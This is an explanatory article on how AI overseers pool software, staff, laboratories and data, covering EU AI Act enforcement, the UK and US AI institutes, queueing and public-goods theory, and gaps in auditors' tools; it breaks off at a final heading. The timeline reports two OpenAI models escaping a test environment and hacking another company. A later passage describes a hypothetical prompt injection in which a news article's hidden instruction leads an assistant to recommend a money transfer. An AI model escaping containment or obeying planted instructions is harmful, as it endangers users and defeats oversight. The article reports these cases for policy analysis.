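# Shared public infrastructure and open tools for overseeing AI

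## What overseers share, and why

Shared oversight infrastructure is the software, laboratories, staff, data and models that public bodies use in common to check AI systems and the firms behind them. An overseer is any body that does this checking for the public, whether a regulator, a government institute, an auditor or a watchdog group. Most overseers are small next to the firms. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit in charge of the European Union's powers over the most advanced models had 36 people when those powers took effect in August 2026. Some overseers respond to this shortage by pooling, which means using the same tool, team, laboratory or dataset instead of each building their own. Pooling may narrow the gap between overseers and firms, or it may only spread scarce resources more evenly among overseers.

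### A hiring system to check

In 2028, the market surveillance authority of a small EU country might receive complaints about a program that ranks job applicants. These authorities are national bodies that check products on the market against EU law, and under the EU's AI Act of 2024 those products include AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example, because such systems may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. The example is set in 2028 because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on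 AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The authority first needs a test method. An evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, with a rule for scoring the result. In this case, an official might write pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, run them all through the program, and count the pairs in which only one application reaches the shortlist. If 12 of those pairs favour the man and 8 the woman, the authority has learned very little, because 20 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about half the time. If the count is 120 to 80, chance alone would produce such a split less than once in a hundred tries, and the authority has evidence to raise with the vendor.

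To get that far, it also needs software that submits the applications and logs the answers, computers to run it on, access to the vendor's system, and a person who knows why a result of 12 against 8 means little. A small authority may have none of these, but other overseers could supply much of this.

| What overseers can pool | What the small authority would get |
|---|---|
| Software | An evaluation framework, meaning a program for writing, running, scoring and logging evaluations |
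| Expertise | A few weeks of a statistician or engineer from a team that serves several regulators |
| Test facilities | Time in a laboratory that already has the computers and secure connections |
| Information | The method and results of another country's authority that tested the same product, or a public list of the bodies that use it |
| Models | An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to draft the paired applications or to serve as a comparison |

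Software is the easiest of these to share, largely because of how its makers license it. An open-source licence lets anyone run, read, change and pass on the code without asking the author. The small authority could therefore see exactly how a framework computes a score and translate the test into its own language. The licence does not oblige the author to fix faults or keep the program working, and most such licences disclaim any warranty. The OECD's *Inspect* entry, in a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes one open-source framework, which the UK government's AI institute created.

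Overseers need legal power to make a vendor open its system, and nothing in the table provides it. The current text of the AI Act's rule on access, in the European Commission's *Article 74*, entitles the authority to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, through a remote connection where appropriate. To get source code, the authority must give reasons, must need the code to judge whether the system complies, and must first have exhausted tests based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. Authorities can propose joint investigations of a category of high-risk system that presents a serious risk in two or more countries, with the EU's AI Office coordinating, but each participant still relies on a power that legislators have already granted.

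Pooling does not supply political will either, and a shared laboratory is of little use to a country that has no staff to send there. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires every member state to give its authorities adequate money, infrastructure and permanently available staff who understand AI, and to report on those resources every two years. States had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that 13 of the 27 had not announced theirs a week before the deadline.

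### Who the overseers are

Market surveillance authorities have the firmest mandate of the main overseers, because EU law creates the role and each state designates a body to fill it. Their powers over AI apply to the provider of the finished system. If the hiring vendor built its product on a larger company's general-purpose model, that company answers to the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, for the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, conduct evaluations and request access to models. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

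The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has more staff but weaker legal powers. It reports having over 100 technical staff. It cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked those developers to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI had no legal means of ending the interruption, and 17 days passed before access resumed.

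Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST in the Department of Commerce. A decision by the commerce secretary gave CAISI its role. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. That title is the centre's new name, which matches an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Most of the centre's published work carries the older name, CAISI.

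Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that a presidential order of June 2026 kept the wider American framework voluntary and ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. The centre also has little funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. It also reports that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. If the former officials are right, a partner that relies on CAISI's findings has to consider who sees them first and who decides whether to release them.

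Auditors are a more mixed group. In the EU, some are officially recognised as conformity assessment bodies. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, these bodies check whether AI systems meet the Act's requirements, after a notifying authority has assessed the bodies themselves. Article 43 of the Act lets the makers of hiring systems check their own products, so the small authority could well be the first outsider to test the system it is reviewing. Other auditors work under contract, often for the firm they examine, and see only what the contract allows. Watchdog groups usually have only the rights of any member of the public, such as the right to request official records.

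### From medicines laboratories to AI institutes

Overseers in other fields pooled their work long before anyone tried it for AI. The main dates are these:

- **1990s:** European authorities link their official medicines laboratories so that they can share testing.
- **Around 2020:** Financial supervisors begin joint work on suptech, the software they use to collect and analyse data on the firms they oversee.
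- **2020:** Amsterdam and Helsinki open algorithm registers, public lists describing the automated systems they use.
- **2024:** AISI releases Inspect, and government AI institutes from several countries launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
- **May 2026:** CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced.
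- **June 2026:** A committee of the US House of Representatives advances a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
- **July 2026:** OpenAI confirms that two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, as Stan reported.
- **August 2026:** The EU AI Office's enforcement powers begin.
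- **September 2026:** AISI temporarily loses access to new models from American developers.
- **October 2026:** The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, calls for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The British government says it will examine how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

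### Two expectations

EU law reflects this hope. The AI Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 152*, calls for common testing structures to "reinforce the capacities of the Member States". The European Commission's *Article 84* requires the Commission to designate at least one, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 84 AI Act Union AI testing support structures* adds that national authorities may ask these structures for independent technical advice. If the same hiring program is on sale in 27 countries, the authorities need only one good test of it, and 26 of them can spend the time they save on products that nobody has yet examined.

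The pessimistic view is that pooling would move the shortage of engineers to a central team, whose few specialists would become a bottleneck for everyone. A shared laboratory would need the same engineers that national authorities are struggling to hire, and a team that serves ten regulators has ten queues of requests. Maintaining common software and agreeing on common methods would also take up skilled staff's time.

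Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Inspect could become the whole field's standard tool and lower costs for new auditing firms, if the government keeps supporting it. They also warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, "its most critical asset". These positions are compatible because another authority can copy software at almost no cost, while an engineer can work for only one authority at a time. How much pooling helps an overseer therefore depends a good deal on whether it lacks software or staff.

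Saving resources by sharing tools also doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between overseers and firms. An authority that tests twice as many systems as before has still fallen behind if firms have released four times as many. A direct test of whether pooling narrows the gap would count the faults found by similar overseers with and without shared tools and compare those counts with what firms were doing in the same years, but most of the available evidence is less direct.

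Theory can show under what conditions sharing saves effort, but not how often overseers meet those conditions. Interviews and surveys show what regulators and auditors believe they lack. These accounts are useful because nobody else knows the daily work as well, but an official who needs a bigger budget has a reason to report a shortage and may not know which faults a better tool would have caught.

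Laboratory comparisons are stronger in one respect, because in a proficiency test many laboratories measure the same sample, so differences in their results come from the laboratories and their methods. The long experience with such tests comes from medicines and food, where a sample contains a definite amount of some substance, but the fairness of a hiring program has no equally settled value to measure against. Agreement between laboratories can also mislead. If they all run the same faulty software, they will all report the same wrong answer, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

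The written records of shared projects are precise about smaller matters. An open-source program's public history shows how many people contributed and how much of the repair work falls on a few maintainers, who review changes and fix faults, but it won't record whether a regulator ever changed a decision because of the program. Budgets show what a government promised or spent on a laboratory, which is some guide to political will and almost none to the quality of the tests. An audit of an algorithm register can establish that a city left systems off its list, but not whether listing them would have led anyone to examine them.

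## When pooling should save effort, in theory

Most of the theory of pooling comes from work on telephone lines, rubbish collection or hospital patients, and much of it applies to overseeing AI. It covers the cost of building a tool, how long cases wait for an expert, who pays for something everyone can use, and the danger that everyone relies on the same faulty tool. Small calculations show how large each effect could be and which assumption it depends on.

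### Fixed costs and case costs

Suppose ten market surveillance authorities each need a platform for testing AI systems, which takes 20 staff-months to build. Each authority then examines five systems, spending 3 staff-months on each. Working separately, the authorities spend 200 staff-months building platforms and 150 examining systems, or 350 in all. If they build one platform together and spend 30 staff-months on coordination, the total falls to 200, a saving of 43%.

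The saving comes entirely from the platform, so it stays at 150 staff-months however many cases there are. With 25 cases each, the authorities would spend 950 staff-months working separately and 800 working together, a saving of only 16%. The argument for a common platform therefore depends on fixed effort making up a large part of the total.

For tests of the most capable systems, that assumption is getting weaker, because running the tests can be expensive even when the software is free. Many of these tests examine agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public comparison of nine models on nine tests cost about $40,000, and that repeating each run eight times to get statistically credible results would cost roughly $320,000. That comparison, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*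 (2025), left one model out of a web-browsing test because running it was expected to cost about $20,000. Harder tasks also need more computing. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

Sharing results can also reduce the work spent on cases. Hugging Face notes that companies, academics and auditors often pay separately for overlapping tests, because few publish results that others could reuse. Suppose the ten authorities' 50 cases concern only ten products, each on sale in five of the countries. If the authorities accept one another's results, ten cases replace 50 and the total falls to 80 staff-months. With 25 cases each and the same overlap, the total would be 200 staff-months instead of 950,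 so this saving does not shrink as the caseload grows. It requires authorities to trust one another's tests, and products to behave in much the same way in every country. A hiring program, for example, might treat applications in Finnish and Portuguese quite differently.

The 30 staff-months for coordination are the least certain number in the example. A common platform saves effort as long as coordination takes less than 180 staff-months, but the work of coordinating may grow faster than membership. Ten authorities form 45 pairs, so 30 staff-months is two-thirds of a staff-month per pair. If every additional pair needs as much, the total saving peaks at about 30 members and disappears at 60. A central body that deals with each member separately would avoid much of this growth.

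Local councils have tried this kind of cooperation for decades. Bel and Sebő (2019), in *Does Inter-Municipal Cooperation Really Reduce Delivery Costs?*, compared 18 statistical studies of councils that shared services. Nine found savings, seven found mixed or insignificant effects, and two found higher costs. Savings were greatest for small municipalities, as the fixed-cost argument predicts, and for those that handed the service to a higher tier of government. In a study of Norwegian fire services, savings shrank as the number of partners rose. Bel and Sebő also found signs of publication bias, so the published record may be too favourable to cooperation. Twelve of the 18 studies concern solid waste, a very different service from software testing.

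British central government has had trouble coordinating shared back-office services. Two centres that took over this work from several departments saved £90 million in their first two and a half years but cost £94 million, according to *Shared service centres*, a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. A later five-centre programme has cost £459 million since 2020, and the government expects net benefits of £1.0 billion over the programme's lifetime. The National Audit Office's *Update on government shared services* (2026) found that nobody at the centre of government had a clear mandate to get departments to join. Finance teams found the move easiest, largely because they had already adopted a common standard. AI overseers might likewise do better to agree on a test method before buying a platform.

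### Waiting for an expert

Sharing staff brings a different gain, because a case no longer waits for one expert while another is idle. Smith and Whitt (1981), in *Resource Sharing For Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, give the example of two groups of telephone lines, one of ten and one of eight. A call can fail in one group while lines in the other are free, which cannot happen if all 18 lines form a single group.

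Queueing theorists call the standard model of this situation the M/M/c queue. The first M means cases arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate. The second M means the length of a case follows an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones. The c is the number of experts, who all take cases from one line. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (Mathijsen, 2017) gives the formulas for how often a case waits and for how long.

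Let *a* be the average number of new cases that arrive in the time an expert needs for one case. With five experts who are each busy 80% of the time, *a* is 4. The Erlang C formula gives the probability *C* that a new case has to wait:

*C* = *A* / (*A* + (1 − *a*/*c*) × *B*)

Here *A* = *a*^*c* / *c*! and *B* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1) / (*c*−1)!, where *c*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *c*. For the five experts, *A* is 8.53 and *B* is 34.33, so *C* is 0.55. The average wait is *C* / (*c* − *a*), which is also about 0.55 case-lengths.

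If each expert has a separate queue, each queue has a *c* of 1 and an *a* of 0.8. *C* is then 0.8, and the average wait is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 case-lengths. For cases that take three months, one shared queue cuts the average wait from a year to about seven weeks.

| How busy the five experts are | Average wait with separate queues (case-lengths) | Average wait with one shared queue (case-lengths) |
|---|---|---|
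| 50% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.55 |
| 80%, with cases arriving five at a time, one for each authority | 4 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 19 | 3.5 |
| More work than they can do | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

At any workload below full capacity, the experts finish the same number of cases under both arrangements, so a shared queue saves waiting time. They could use that gain to take on more work. If they are busy 80% of the time, they could accept about 19% more cases before the average wait returned to 4 case-lengths.

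The gain is smaller when cases arrive together. A major model release might give each of five authorities a new case on the same day. In separate queues, each expert receives one of the five, and the average wait is still 4 case-lengths. In the shared queue, all five cases arrive at once for the same group of experts, so the average wait rises from 0.55 to about 2.3 case-lengths. Pooling then cuts the wait by 43% instead of 86%, unless one examination of the model can serve all five authorities.

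No arrangement of queues helps when work keeps arriving faster than experts can do it. If six cases arrive every three months and the experts can finish only five, the backlog grows by about four cases a year whether the queues are shared or separate. A shared queue can make matters worse if it attracts more requests. *Chasing Tails* (2026) simulated customers who decide whether to join a queue. When customers judged queues by the average wait, the shared queue did better than separate ones in all 27 settings up to full capacity. Beyond full capacity, separate queues could do better because too many people joined the shared one.

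The model also assumes that any expert can take any case and works equally fast under either system. Rothkopf and Rech (1987), in *Perspectives on Queues*, doubted this for queues of people and complained that nobody had published before-and-after studies. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* later reported one, using a hospital emergency department's records from 2007 to 2010. When each doctor had a separate list of patients, the average stay was 17% shorter and the average wait 9% shorter than under a pooled system. Interviews and observation suggested that doctors with their own patients did more to keep them moving through the department. This evidence comes from only one department, but Purdue University's *In the Queue* also reports that people work more slowly when they serve a single shared queue.

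An official who has followed one vendor for years may similarly work faster on that vendor's next product than someone from a central pool who doesn't know the vendor. *Optimal Partition for Multi-Type Queueing System* (2021) notes that when cases vary greatly in length, the benefit of separating the quick ones can outweigh the advantage of a common line. A shared team could reserve one engineer for short questions so that they do not wait behind a six-month investigation.

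### Who builds the common tool

Economists call open software and published test results public goods. One authority can use them without leaving less for the others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using them. This encourages free riding, or leaving the work to someone else.

Suppose a tool takes 20 staff-months to build and would save each of ten authorities 8 staff-months. Together they would save 80 staff-months for 20 staff-months of work, but an authority that built the tool alone would put in 12 more than it saved, so each may wait for another to start. If one of the ten is larger and would save 25 staff-months, it has reason to build the tool by itself, and the other nine can use it without contributing. It has much less reason to add features that only the other nine need.

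The amount of free riding depends on how separate efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city's defences to explain a distinction that the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew in 1983. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, its defence is a best-shot good. If it has a single wall and attackers will climb over the lowest point, its defence is a weakest-link good. In the ordinary case, called total effort, the wall's strength depends on the sum of everyone's work.

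In Varian's model, each person weighs the cost of effort against their own benefit from a system that works. With a best-shot or total-effort good, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. With a weakest-link good, extra effort achieves nothing unless everyone matches it, so the person with the lowest ratio sets everyone's level of effort. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the expected pattern in experiments, with the least free riding in weakest-link goods and the most in best-shot goods.

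The kinds of infrastructure that overseers share fall in different places, and some combine several types:

| Shared infrastructure | How efforts combine | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation software and suptech | Best shot for writing it, total effort for maintaining it | One body pays and builds mainly for its own needs |
| Open models | Best shot | Few bodies can afford to make a good one |
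| Joint tests and exchanged results | Total effort for the results, weakest link for keeping test questions secret | One leak can spoil a test for everyone |
| Algorithm registers | Total effort for general information, weakest link for tracing every user of a faulty system | A missing entry hides a user |
| Laboratories and expert teams | Best shot for setting them up, but users then compete for time | Queues |
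| Enforcement across a single market | Weakest link where firms can choose their authority | The laxest authority sets the level |

Laboratories and teams are not pure public goods, because their time is limited. Users free ride on a team by sending it more work than they pay for. Fees or quotas could limit this, whereas charging for a copy of open software would mostly discourage people from using it.

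The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest for pooling to fix. Suppose nine authorities catch 90% of faulty hiring systems and a tenth catches 40%. If a vendor can choose which authority examines its product, and the others accept the result, it will choose the tenth. Raising the other nine authorities' detection rate to 95% would then protect nobody. A shared tool could help by making a decent test cheap enough for the tenth authority to run, which in Varian's terms raises the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. But the tool would do little if the tenth country's government preferred not to find faults.

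### Faults that everyone misses

Common-mode failure matters most when separate tools would have caught different faults. Suppose each tool misses the fault in 10% of faulty systems. If three authorities test the same system with three different tools whose errors are independent, all three miss the fault in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of faulty systems. If they all use one tool in the same way, they all miss it in 10%.

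This contrast depends heavily on independence, and separate tools may be less independent than they look. Suppose half of each tool's misses are faults that none of the three can detect, perhaps because their makers all relied on the same published method. The three tools together would miss about 5% of faults, so adding two tools would halve the misses, not reduce them a hundredfold as in the simple calculation. The added tools would also produce more false alarms. If each tool independently flags 5% of sound systems by mistake, at least one of the three will flag about 14% of them.

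The calculation also assumes that all three authorities test the same system. If they divide the products among themselves and test each one once, 10% of faults escape whether the tools are separate or shared. Separate tools would still tend to miss different kinds of faults, and a fault that one authority found might prompt the others to look again. But overseers cannot save effort by testing each product once and also keep the protection of three independent tests. They could test most products once and reserve repeated tests for those where a missed fault would do the most harm.

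Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing a tool can lower the quality of decisions even when the tool doesn't fail. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would pick the best remaining candidate based on an independent judgement.

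Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators that each of two firms does best to adopt, whatever the other does. Yet the firms would hire better people overall if neither used it. The proof requires that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than its second choice. It also requires that the firm hiring second does better when the firm before it ranks less accurately. The harm disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking would give the firms the two best candidates.

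When one authority finds a fault, the discovery can protect people everywhere, so overseers do not compete for faults as firms compete for staff. The closest parallel to hiring is choosing what to inspect. If two authorities work down the same list of risk scores, one error in the list misdirects both. If one of them used an independent list, it might inspect a dangerous product that the shared list ranked near the bottom.

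The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the welfare lost in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. It left open how large the loss is in several other models.

A more practical reply is that open code lets more people find the fault, and one repair can then reach every user. How much this helps depends on how many people read the code, which may be very few even when thousands run the program. If each reader independently has a 2% chance of noticing a certain fault within a year, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 87% with 100 readers but only 10% with five.

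Researchers have found faults in shared tests. Hugging Face reports that the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard discovered a leak of test data in one of its set-ups by analysing logs, and removed the set-up in December 2025. It also reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of a popular customer-service test. An authority that relied on either would have had misleading scores until the fault was found. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for the Inspect framework, have also warned about monoculture.

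### Observations that would test the arguments

Staff time records would be the most useful evidence on costs. They would support the argument for a common platform if authorities spent fewer staff-months per case after adopting it, counting time in meetings, and if the smallest authorities gained most. The argument would look weak if authorities kept their old software running alongside the new, or if nearly all their spending went on individual cases.

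To test the queueing argument, a shared team would need to record when each request arrived, when work began and how long it took. Shorter waits at a similar workload would support pooling, while longer handling times would suggest that experts no longer knew their cases as well. If everyone is always busy and the backlog still grows, the team needs more people or fewer requests.

The theory of best-shot goods predicts that one or two institutions will pay for a tool that many others use. The theory would be wrong about overseers if many authorities regularly contributed money or code without being required to. Firms' choices would provide evidence of a weakest link, for instance if vendors moved to countries whose authorities found few faults and products from those countries later caused more complaints in other countries.

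Common-mode failure is the easiest of these to study by experiment. Researchers could plant known faults in a set of AI systems and give them to several overseers with different tools. Keeping more than one tool would be valuable if they missed different faults, but if they mostly missed the same ones, the extra tools would add cost and little protection. The reply about open code can be tested against a project's public history, which can show when a fault entered the program, when someone reported it, and whether that person came from outside the team that wrote it.

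## What regulators and auditors say they lack

Pooling resources can only help if overseers lack things that they could share. Researchers have studied this mostly by asking regulators and auditors what they need. Regulators say they lack skills, tools and leadership. Auditors complain as much about access to data as about such shortages, and no shared tool can guarantee that access.

### A hub for British regulators

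The UK relies on its existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. The government's Office for AI commissioned the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) to find out how ready those regulators were. The researchers first had to compile a list of regulators because no single list existed, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. It ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which regulates horseshoeing. The researchers then interviewed staff at large, medium and small regulators and piloted a survey.

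Interviewees reported gaps in the regulatory system as a whole, within their organisations and among individual staff. The organisational gaps were the most prominent. Regulators lacked the ability to take in new knowledge about AI, share it and use it in their everyday work, which the researchers call absorptive capacity. Interviewees largely blamed a lack of strong senior leadership. An engineer shared between regulators could test a product for them but could not make their managers act on the result. A common vocabulary would be easier to supply than strong leadership, and one interviewee complained that "people are talking about the same thing but in different ways".

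Gilbert + Tobin report that the regulators unanimously opposed a single AI regulator. They also did not want a coordinating unit inside government, because it might threaten their independence. They valued their existing forums, but these covered only some regulators and lacked stable funding. Aitken and colleagues concluded that any shared solution should be voluntary, with strong incentives to take part, that it should be useful to regulators of every size, and that a neutral, politically independent organisation with recognised expertise should run it.

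They proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, which would study how firms use AI, look for gaps in regulation, train staff, build shared tools and help regulators share people and equipment. It would be based at an independent centre of excellence in AI. The Turing fits that description, so it stood to gain from the proposal, though the proposal may still be a good one. The report's plan also relied on government to fund the hub's creation, so the interviewees had little to lose by supporting it.

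In a 2023 white paper, the UK government asked whether a pooled team of AI experts would be the most effective way to fill regulators' gaps. It also mentioned the alternative of supporting existing cooperation, such as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of regulators with digital responsibilities. Its response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, leaned towards the alternative, citing a pilot advice service for AI innovators, run through the DRCF, and work on "common regulator capability".

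The government also announced £10 million to help regulators develop research and practical tools. Thomas and Krook welcomed the money in *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean* but wrote that regulators would need more. Split equally among 50 regulators, it would give each £200,000, perhaps enough for two engineers for a year.

The resulting DRCF hub advised companies, although the DRCF reports that it also strengthened cooperation between regulators. The Turing turned its own research into *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool*, a report and a spreadsheet that regulators can use to rate their capability at three levels of detail. This helps a regulator describe more precisely what it lacks, but the regulator still has to find engineers elsewhere. Political priorities have also changed. According to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the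 UK*, the white paper envisaged regulators using their enforcement powers on AI, whereas the Labour government's action plan encourages them to promote AI innovation.

### Financial authorities in 2026

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, draws on a survey of 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other financial authorities. Asked about priorities for overseeing AI, 98 of 124 authorities (79%) chose investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments, and the same number chose clearer guidance. Investment in supervisors was a priority for only 44% of financial firms and 47% of AI vendors.

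Authorities in poorer countries seem to be worse off. In advanced economies, 31% of authorities had begun to scale up AI in their own work, compared with 9% in emerging and developing economies, where authorities reported more severe shortages of expertise and money. An authority that cannot get its own software past a pilot may also struggle with shared software, so it might need to be given staff to help use it.

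The 79% figure is limited evidence that authorities want to pool resources, because the option combined tools, skills and test environments, and respondents could choose several priorities. An authority that chose it might want software, engineers or a laboratory, and might not be willing to share any of them. Using AI inside an authority takes different skills from testing a bank's model, so an authority's slow adoption of AI is only a rough sign that its oversight is weak.

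### Tools for auditors

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed account of what auditors need, though it is now partly out of date. It catalogues 390 tools for auditing AI, including checklists and databases as well as software, based on searches from August 2022 to September 2023. It also draws on 27 interviews with 35 auditors and tool builders at 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, newsrooms and government agencies.

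They sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit:

| Stage | Tools | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Finding harms and choosing what to audit | 43 | Few tools for working with the people affected |
| Setting standards | 184 | Many principles and checklists; only 8% include code or data |
| Getting data or model access from a company | 12 | For-profit firms built 75% of them, and auditors distrusted company control |
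| Collecting data independently | 42 | Programs that copy data from websites need constant repair |
| Analysing performance | 116 | Doubts about whether some methods are valid |
| Communicating results | 2 | Both only help people visualise datasets |
| Pressing for change | 13 | Interviewees rarely mentioned using any |

The counts add up to 412, so some tools apparently belong to more than one stage. The paper's summary table gives slightly higher numbers. In both sets of numbers, there are about five times as many tools for setting standards and analysing performance as there are for finding harms, communicating results and pressing for change.

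Auditors spent much of their time making sense of data, and hardly any of these tools helped with that. A government auditor said that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are" and how they fit together. The researchers found no tool designed to help auditors manage or clean data. Other auditors could not get the data at all. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," one civil society auditor said. Collecting it without permission carried legal risks, and in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising with data that users had donated.

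For these reasons, Ojewale and colleagues asked for infrastructure covering the whole audit instead of more evaluation tools. To illustrate, suppose an audit leads to change only if the auditor finds the right system (80% likely), gets the data (20%), analyses it correctly (80%) and persuades someone to act (50%). If these chances are independent, about 6% of audits lead to change. Perfect analysis would raise that to 8%, whereas a 60% chance of getting the data would raise it to 19%. Interviewees suggested, for example, an independent public archive of data and a compulsory standard interface through which researchers could test online platforms.

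The sample limits how far these findings apply. The researchers recruited people through their professional networks and referrals, 22 of the 27 interviews were in North America, and the catalogue contains mostly English-language tools from Western organisations. Accounts from 35 people cannot show how common each problem is, but they do explain why so much of the work was still undone despite the large number of tools.

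### Which gaps remain

Some of the gaps have narrowed since 2023. Auditors can now use Inspect, a free, general framework, and the AI Act's access rules should help market surveillance authorities, but not journalists or watchdog groups, get data from providers.

Other complaints have persisted. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists inconsistent documentation and a lack of standard audit tools and metrics among the main obstacles. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of leading AI companies rely on public information and products. Companies usually grant deeper access under individual contracts, and they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, the lowest matching the best current practice. The top two are not yet feasible, and auditors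 could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

Access to models is a problem even for AISI, which the Ada Lovelace Institute credits with world-class technical capacity. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access, set release conditions and intervene when it identifies harms, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

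Two responses from 2026 address the lack of common terms and methods. In the first, the auditing company Eticas publishes part of the list of risks it uses in its own audits. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) note in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that at least 74 such lists exist and that almost none include a method for turning a named risk into a test and a grade.

The worked example for the Eticas method puts an email address into a model's context and measures how often the model reveals it. GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023, never revealed the address when simply asked, but did so 51% of the time after seeing one example of a model leaking personal information, and 84% of the time after seeing three. The average is 45%, which hides how sharply the rate rose. The Eticas method grades the worst result instead, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade.

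The figures come from a published benchmark, not an audit of a client's system, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the grading thresholds a first attempt. Eticas lets anyone reuse its categories and 32 of its 70 specific risks, but keeps most of its test designs and thresholds private. Two auditors could therefore adopt the same definition of a risk and still give the same system different grades. The open material comes closer to the shared vocabulary the Turing interviewees wanted than to the standard methods auditors wanted.

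A second response, *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026), proposes a common way to write rules that a computer can check. It argues that every team running AI agents now writes its own rules, monitoring software and audit records, and that these are incompatible. In its hypothetical example, an AI assistant at a financial firm reads a news article containing an attacker's hidden instruction to recommend a money transfer. The assistant puts the recommendation in a draft email to a client, and a busy manager sends it. The logs record everything, but nobody had written a rule allowing text from news sources to inform summaries but not to produce recommendations.

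A shared format could let the firm use one rule to block such an email, test the assistant and alert a person. For the hiring program, a rule might forbid the ranking step from receiving applicants' names, and an authority could check the records automatically. The rule would not catch a program that infers an applicant's sex from their school or hobbies, so the authority would still need its paired applications. Kumar and Jha are developing a prototype for agents that process data. They base their claim that the field lacks such a format on their own reading of a selection of systems, and have left a structured survey for later work.

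### Asking for a tool and using it

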